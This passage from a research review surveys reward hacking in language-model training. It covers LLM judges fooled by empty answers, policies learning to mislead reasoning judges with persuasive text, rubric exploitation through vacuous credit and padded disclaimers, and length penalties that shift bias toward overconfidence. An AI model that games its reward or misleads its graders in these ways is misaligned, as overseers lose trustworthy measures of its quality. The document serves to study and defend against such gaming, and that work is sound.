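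They instead retrained the judge. They started with an existing set of 160,000 answers labeled correct or incorrect. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task, and labeled it incorrect. None of these sentences matched the ten empty answers in the test. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

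| Judge based on Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 original examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training as a judge produced most of the drop in the average rate at which the judge was fooled, and adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors. The repair did not make the judge too strict, as its agreement with human experts was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's. The 32-billion-parameter version was slightly easier to fool, with an average rate of 0.8 percent and a highest rate of 5.4 percent.

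Zhao and colleagues did not report a new training run with the repaired judge, so their study does not show whether it would have prevented the collapse. A fixed list of ten answers is a much weaker test than a policy that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever works. The repair also targets the beginnings of solutions, and the researchers leave open whether closing phrases, such as a claim to have checked the result, would fool the judge.

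Huang and colleagues tested a more robust judge in training. They used xVerify-3B, an existing open-source judge that gives a verdict without written reasoning, and its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. They attribute this partly to the lack of reasoning that an answer could manipulate. But omitting the reasoning isn't enough to protect a judge, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave only a "YES" or "NO" in the run that collapsed. How a judge is trained probably matters more than the format of its verdict.

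### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Written reasons would make a judge's reward more trustworthy if they showed that the judge had identified what matters. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, had 19 models choose the better of two answers and list five reasons, and counted how many of the expert's points appeared in each model's list. Even the best models included only about 40 percent.

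In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the expert. The reasons from o3 matched three of the expert's four points and included that the other answer exceeded the limit and never named the app. The reasons from o3-mini, which included praise for emoji and clear labels, matched none. Across the test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini found almost 50 percent fewer of the experts' points.

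Experts can overlook valid points, so a judge with a low score may still have good reasons. Lai and colleagues used a more lenient test, based only on whether the judge had identified the main reason for the preference. On one set of human preferences, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave the wrong reason in 11.7 percent of its correct verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning in 12.5 percent, and the open model gpt-oss-120b in 37.9 percent. Reasoning usually lowered this rate, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.9 to 29.5 percent.

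Two groups found that training a judge only on whether its verdicts are correct can make its reasons worse. Both reduced the problem by rewarding a correct verdict only when the reasons were also good.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' points found, general tasks (Wang) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Experts' points found, creative writing (Wang) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
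| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason (Lai, 14B judge) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

When Wang and colleagues trained a judge on verdicts alone, the share of its reasons in which it praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Checking the evidence takes more effort than a shortcut, but it earns no extra reward if both lead to the same verdict.

Neither test shows that the stated reasons produced the verdict. A judge could learn to write what an expert would say while choosing the answer for other reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Editing an answer to remove the feature a judge cites, as in the rewriting tests described earlier, would be a more direct check.

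Better reasons also seemed to produce better policies. When Lai and colleagues used 14-billion-parameter judges, the policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.4 with the verdict-only judge and to 61.7 with the judge also trained on reasons. But all of the improvement over the starting model came from three chat benchmarks that LLM judges score. The policy scored slightly lower than the starting model on the five tests of mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions.

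Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give a reason to distrust gains of this kind. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores without reference solutions. Policies trained against judges that gave only a score earned nearly perfect rewards from those judges but poor scores from the reference judge. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

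Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem, because scores from the reference judge kept rising. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy had learned to mislead the reference judge as well. Its answers often failed to do what the user had asked but included text that led the judge to rate them highly. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against this pattern did not help.

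The deception also worked on a judge not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. Wang and colleagues had used the same section to show that their judge trained better policies.

The reasoning judges had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason without those examples were easier to exploit, and the policies trained with them fooled them but not the reference judge. Imitating a stronger judge's reasoning therefore brought the smaller judges closer to its verdicts, including its mistakes. The researchers discovered the deception by reading more than 100 of the policy's answers themselves.

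## Training against written grading criteria

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid, and an AI judge checks each criterion separately. This gives the judge more guidance than an instruction to pick the better answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026) tested whether policies still exploit such rewards. They found two separate problems. Judges marked criteria as met when they were not, and answers that did meet the criteria got worse in ways the rubrics hardly covered.

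### Why developers adopted rubrics

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer that a program can check. Reward models trained on preferences can score the answers, but they need many comparisons and tend to favor surface features such as length. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed rubrics as an option between automatic checking and preference-trained reward models. They had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. For a prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis, the rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours and, with slightly less weight, an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

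A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, grading answers against a rubric, scored 35.9 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The policy scored 23.9 percent when the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. It scored 31.7 percent when the judge saw a reference answer but no rubric, so much of the improvement may have come from the reference answers.

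Rubrics can also work with very little preference data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a language model propose criteria that explained a preference label, and revise them until a judge using the criteria picked the preferred answer. They kept a varied set of about 60 criteria from 70 labeled pairs. With these criteria, the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91 percent on RewardBench 2, up from 74.37 percent without them. A reward model trained from the same base model on 26 million pairs scored 78.20 percent. However, the judge could already recognize good answers fairly well without the criteria, and another trained reward model of similar size reached 86.5 percent.

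Developers can read written criteria and change one without retraining a network. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists this transparency and control among the main reasons for using rubrics. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, covered in a later section, apply a similar idea to safety.

### Turning criteria into a reward

For each criterion k, the judge outputs gₖ = 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. The weight wₖ is positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as

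R = [Σ₊ wₖ · gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|,

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns by including what it should and avoiding what it should not. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
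| Names the warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises giving plenty of fluids | 3 | No | Yes |
| Gives an unsafe dose of medicine | −2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 | (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8 |

Answer B gets a higher reward even though its dose could harm the child, because the advice about fluids outweighs the mistake. If the rubric lacked the third criterion, B would get a perfect 1.0. Both results can occur even when the judge makes no errors. A judge that mistook "keep the child comfortable" for advice about fluids would also raise A's reward to 1.0.

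### One policy, two judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt (16 in this case) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each domain they trained the policy twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which costs substantially more to run.

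A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers used the panel only for evaluation. Their reference reward counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree that it is. Since the answers and rubrics are identical, any gap between the two rewards comes from the graders.

Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. Most of its errors favored the policy. In science, it wrongly credited 20 percent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4 percent.

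### Credit that the panel rejected

During training, the reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply in both domains, while the panel's reward rose much less and then leveled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, a mild version of the overoptimization curves described earlier.

Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate to measure how much of the apparent progress was false. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. For example, if the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 100 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a total weight of 65, the rate is 65 percent.

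| | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The rate would be above zero even for a policy that never changed, because a criterion that the judge has just begun to credit is more likely to reflect a random error than one it credits every time. The high starting rates therefore do not show that the policy had already learned to exploit the judge. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer. The evidence for exploitation is stronger because the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had stalled. The strong judge's reward stayed close to the panel's, and the rate showed no upward trend.

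HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader, provides a separate check. The score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the policy's score reached 31.9 percent and stayed near that level. Larger policies were no less prone to exploitation. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

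### Three kinds of judging error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions by kind of error. The table illustrates each kind with invented answers to one medical criterion, which requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution, or thinner blood.

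| Judging error | Share of cases | Answer that the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | States that plasma increases more than red cells but never mentions hemodilution |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Mentions that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, from which the judge infers the rest |
| Accepts a related claim as the required one | 29.4% | States that total blood volume increases |

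GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. The researchers suggest that the errors reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics in general. But both judges are OpenAI models and one pipeline classified all the errors, so judges from other developers might fail differently.

*MetaRubric* (2026) explains how training can spread a judge's grading errors. It uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where a judge accepts a generic statement in place of the specific information or action that a criterion requires. An answer that omits the required action can then receive the same reward as one that includes it. Because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, it reinforces both equally.

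### Checking the panel against experts

The panel consists of language models, so its verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues used macro-F1 to compare all the graders' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as met or not met. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing passes and recognizing failures.

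Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker judge. But gpt-oss-120b, the strong judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. There is therefore little reason to assume the panel is right when the two disagree. Experts might have accepted many of the credits behind the 15 to 28 percent exploitation rates.

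The expert labels covered different rubrics and answers from older GPT-4 models, so they test the panel's general competence rather than its verdicts in this experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth. They also trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

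Even a perfect judge can reward the wrong behavior if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the final policy trained with the strong judge to the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

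| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics suggests a reason. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, made up 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6 percent. Over the training run, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second group that they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest increase, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

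Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not to have a higher error rate per claim (−0.01). The policy may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

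The graders without a rubric were not neutral either, because they were told to rate conciseness and relevance and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions partly explain the low overall ratings. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in all three models' ratings.

A stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge beat its starting model only 37.6 percent of the time.

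More balanced rubrics may help. HealthBench puts 22.5 percent of its weight on errors and unwanted content. On its prompts, the panel's choices with and without the rubric agreed 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for the RubricHub rubrics. Useful criteria that penalize errors are difficult to write, though. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their generated rubrics, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suspect that language models struggle to anticipate which mistakes a policy will make.

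### Deciding when to stop

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy itself, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy is to write the same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)], per token.

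If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.22. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Answers written with the rubric are hard to match. Under the weak judge in medicine, the panel gave them rewards of 0.75 to 0.83, about twice the highest reward the policy received without seeing the rubric.

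Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the judge's own reward gave no reason to stop. The practical benefit was modest. For the medical policies trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the judge's reward.

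The gap cannot show what a rubric omits, because it measures progress toward answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though graders without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Planting a known bias

Researchers can test methods for detecting reward hacking more directly if they know what the policy is exploiting and when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such a test with a second judge that looked for one planted feature and added 0.5 to the ordinary judge's score whenever the feature appeared. The planted features were particular words, a fixed format, blessing phrases and self-praise.

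A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started earlier when the rewarded feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. The word "AI" spread for a similar reason in Hahm and colleagues' study. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

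Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation without being told which feature they had planted. It detected all six cases, and its estimate of when exploitation began was never more than six steps outside the reference range. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Developers can use the agent to decide when to investigate, but it does not repair the reward. Wang and colleagues tested it on one planted bias at a time, whereas an ordinary judge may have many.

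### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the reward harder to exploit. At each training step, they removed a random 30 or 50 percent of a rubric's criteria before calculating the reward. All answers to the same prompt were graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable.

Dropout, which removes grading criteria at random, penalizes reliance on any one criterion. Suppose one answer beats the average by 10 points on one criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of removal, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1.6. A template that exploits one criterion therefore gives the policy a much noisier signal than a broadly better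 answer. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their reference was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the highest reference score during training, then the average over steps 400 to 600.

| 8-billion-parameter policy | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
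|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (HealthBench-Hard) | 31.2 → 28.2 | 30.9 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| Science (ResearchQA) | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 69.8 → 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the later decline but barely changed the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would have given a much better policy than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers cannot tell where the peak is. Its benefit persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data, but they ran each condition only once. Smaller models also improved in most settings, by up to 5.3 points.

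Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because dropping each criterion independently with 50 percent probability removes both members of a pair only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the reference scores further. A competing approach, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below the score from ordinary training. Both forms of dropout only remove criteria, so neither can supply one that the original rubric lacks.

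### Writing better rubrics

Language models often leave criteria out of the rubrics they write. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen partly because the worse answer was often longer or better formatted. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often three judges then chose the better answer.

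| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires asking for the rate, but the generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3 percent over one that includes this question. Across five methods, generated rubrics contained only 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Sampling 32 rubrics instead of 4 did not improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent.

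The method from Xie and colleagues was among the five. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it reached 56.8 percent, almost the same as the 56.4 percent that model reached with no rubric. Its good result on RewardBench 2 evidently does not carry over to pairs selected to mislead a judge.

Judges still make errors when people write the rubrics. Some judges recognized that an answer had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it met more of the other criteria. The results also do not prove that people must write every rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained with rubrics generated from reference answers scored slightly higher on HealthBench (35.9 percent) than those trained with physicians' rubrics (34.8 percent). Policies trained with rubrics generated without reference answers scored 32.0 percent.

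Developers can also change how they combine the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that policies trained with a weighted sum covered more content but gave less appropriate medical answers than the untrained model. Points from easy criteria had made up for failures on critical ones. The paper proposes grouping criteria that an answer must satisfy together, which improved appropriateness without reducing coverage. In the fever example, suppose an answer earns the 7 points for warning signs and safe dosing only if it gets both right. Answer A would keep its reward of 0.7, while B's would fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

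*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. The system writes such answers, asks a separate judge to confirm the defect, and revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. Across nine test sets, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. They also produced the best trained policy in 13 of 15 settings. However, one language model writes the flawed answers, judges them and revises the rubric, so the rubric can still miss defects that the model does not recognize.

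## A length penalty that produced overconfidence

Length is the best-known spurious feature in reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that learned rewards rose with answer length and that policies trained on them became verbose. Researchers have since proposed many corrections. The simplest subtracts a penalty for every token. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested such a penalty in training. The policy wrote shorter answers but also became more confident and less accurate.

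### Biases that remain in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two lead authors, tested reward models for biases that can be present before a length penalty is applied. It covered four current models and an older one based on DeBERTa. The length test used grade-school math problems and compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of either 170 or 480 words. The overconfidence test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. In the sycophancy test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right.

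| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is short | Picks the correct answer when it is long | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
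| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer answers. It performs at chance when the correct answer is short and does well only when the correct answer is much longer than the wrong one. The four newer models are biased toward shorter answers because their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length and, on these problems, overcorrected.

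The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On some other question sets, the difference was close to zero. Style had a weaker effect. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of ten language models, and these measures had an average correlation of about 0.1 with the rewards. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

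### Shorter answers, higher confidence

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, the last model in the table. They changed the reward to

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. That is a heavy penalty, since GPT-5's answers averaged about 17.5 points from this reward model in the gibberish experiment described earlier.

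| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | – | Unchanged |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair worked. The policy's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

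Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. The numbers only partly support this, because confidence rose by 4 points while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15. Shortening the answers may also have lowered accuracy more directly, for example by leaving out facts or steps that would have helped the policy reach the answer. The experiment does not separate the two effects. The penalty also probably did much more than cancel a bias, because this reward model had no strong preference for length. Its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length across RewardBench 2, but it undervalued long correct answers in math.

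### How removing one bias strengthens another

Under a length penalty, a policy that drops "I'm not entirely sure" earns a higher reward both because its response is shorter and because reward models already score hedging lower.

A small model from the paper's appendix shows how this can happen even if the correction leaves the reward for confidence unchanged. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. People care only about quality. The three features are normally distributed across the starting model's answers. Longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and somewhat better (0.3), while confidence and quality are unrelated. At β = 1, the optimal policy's average for a feature is the sum of that feature's correlations with the features in the reward, counting its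 correlation with itself as 1. For confidence, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Average under the optimal policy | Original reward | Length removed from the reward | Length penalized instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Longer answers hedged more, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down. Removing it raises confidence, even though the reward for confidence is the same in all three columns. Quality falls because longer answers also tended to be better. In general, removing a length reward of size a changes confidence by −ρ · a/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence. The formula for quality is the same, with the correlation between length and quality in place of ρ. If both correlations are zero, removing the length reward changes neither confidence nor quality.

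Spurious features are usually related in practice. Lamparth and colleagues measured the link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged each post's writer to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, answers that took the writer's side were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, the verdicts had no reliable link with length. Sycophancy also did not change significantly in the training experiment, which shows that a correlation makes substitution possible but not certain.

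The paper calls this failure "reward bias substitution". It has precedents in image classification, where suppressing one shortcut made classifiers rely more on others. The argument also applies to DPO, because one published version of DPO with a length penalty has the same ideal solution as the penalized reward in the experiment.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as those in RewardBench 2. A policy trained with the reward model writes different answers, which depend on the model it started from. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this difference can completely hide the effect of a correction. They keep the reward model, the correction, the test answers and the true quality of every answer the same, and vary only the starting model. The table adapts their four cases to length and confidence,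 with β = 1 and correlations of 0.5, or 0.25 where marked "slightly".

| Longer answers from the starting model are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| Worse and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another bias has grown |
| Slightly better and less confident | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| Better | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

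Any score calculated from the fixed test answers, including accuracy, win rates and the correlation between reward and length, is identical in all four rows because nothing in the calculation has changed. Knowing the true quality of each test answer would not help distinguish the rows. The result fits Malik and colleagues' finding that high-scoring reward models could train poor policies when the reward model and the policy had different base models.

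The theorem shows that no such score is right for every starting model, but it doesn't show how often fixed tests mislead developers in practice. It also applies only when the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. If developers sample the test answers from the starting model and know β, they can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely produces.

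### Testing the newly trained policy

By a second theorem, developers have enough evidence to judge the correction if they train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare their answers on true quality and on every spurious feature other than the one corrected. The correction has succeeded if quality rises and no other feature changes. If quality does not rise and another feature changes, the bias has moved. If quality falls and no other feature changes, the correction has removed something useful.

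This proof is short because the paper defines the outcomes by these same measurements. The practical advice that follows from it is more useful. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short reinforcement learning run or best-of-n selection, using at least two starting models from different families. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report how much the correction changed the overall size of the scores, since shrinking the scores acts like raising β.

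The standard is hard to meet because it requires a measure of true quality, and developers use reward models because they lack one. It also covers only the features on the developers' list. Automated searches like the one in the section on inherited values can lengthen the list but never complete it. By this standard, the length-penalty experiment is good evidence that a penalty can fail, but it used only one starting model and one reward model, so it cannot show how often that happens.

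### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

| Evidence on the new answers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but the paper did not report the other features needed | 12 |
| No measurement of quality | 13 |

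None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. Some of the 12 remedies in the middle row may have worked as described despite the missing evidence. For two of the five papers in the top row, the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), one of those two, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. In the new test, with five reward models, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on the AlpacaEval prompts. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four current reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On math problems, the correction made the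 answers selected by one reward model 3.6 points less accurate.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues tried a correction inside the reward model. To find the direction for length, they took the model's final internal state for many long correct answers and for short correct answers to the same questions, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the resulting direction p to length 1 and removed it from the internal state h of every new answer before the last layer computed the score:

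h′ = h − (p · h) p.

For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this raised accuracy on long correct answers from 56.2 to 75.5 percent and barely changed accuracy on short ones. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the increase from 67.7 to 69.8 percent was not statistically significant. Using a similar direction for hedging reduced the average accuracy loss on hedged correct answers from 22.6 points to about zero.

The hedging correction also preserved some sensible preferences. On multiple-choice math, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer essentially every time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After the correction, it preferred the direct version 59.9 percent of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 50.8 percent when it could not. Removing the directions for length, position, hedging and stated confidence together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench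 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

Removing a single direction worked less well for sycophancy. It reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it also either reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks. The researchers conclude that the reward model represents agreement and useful information along much the same direction. They expect its preference for particular models' styles to be just as hard to remove this way.

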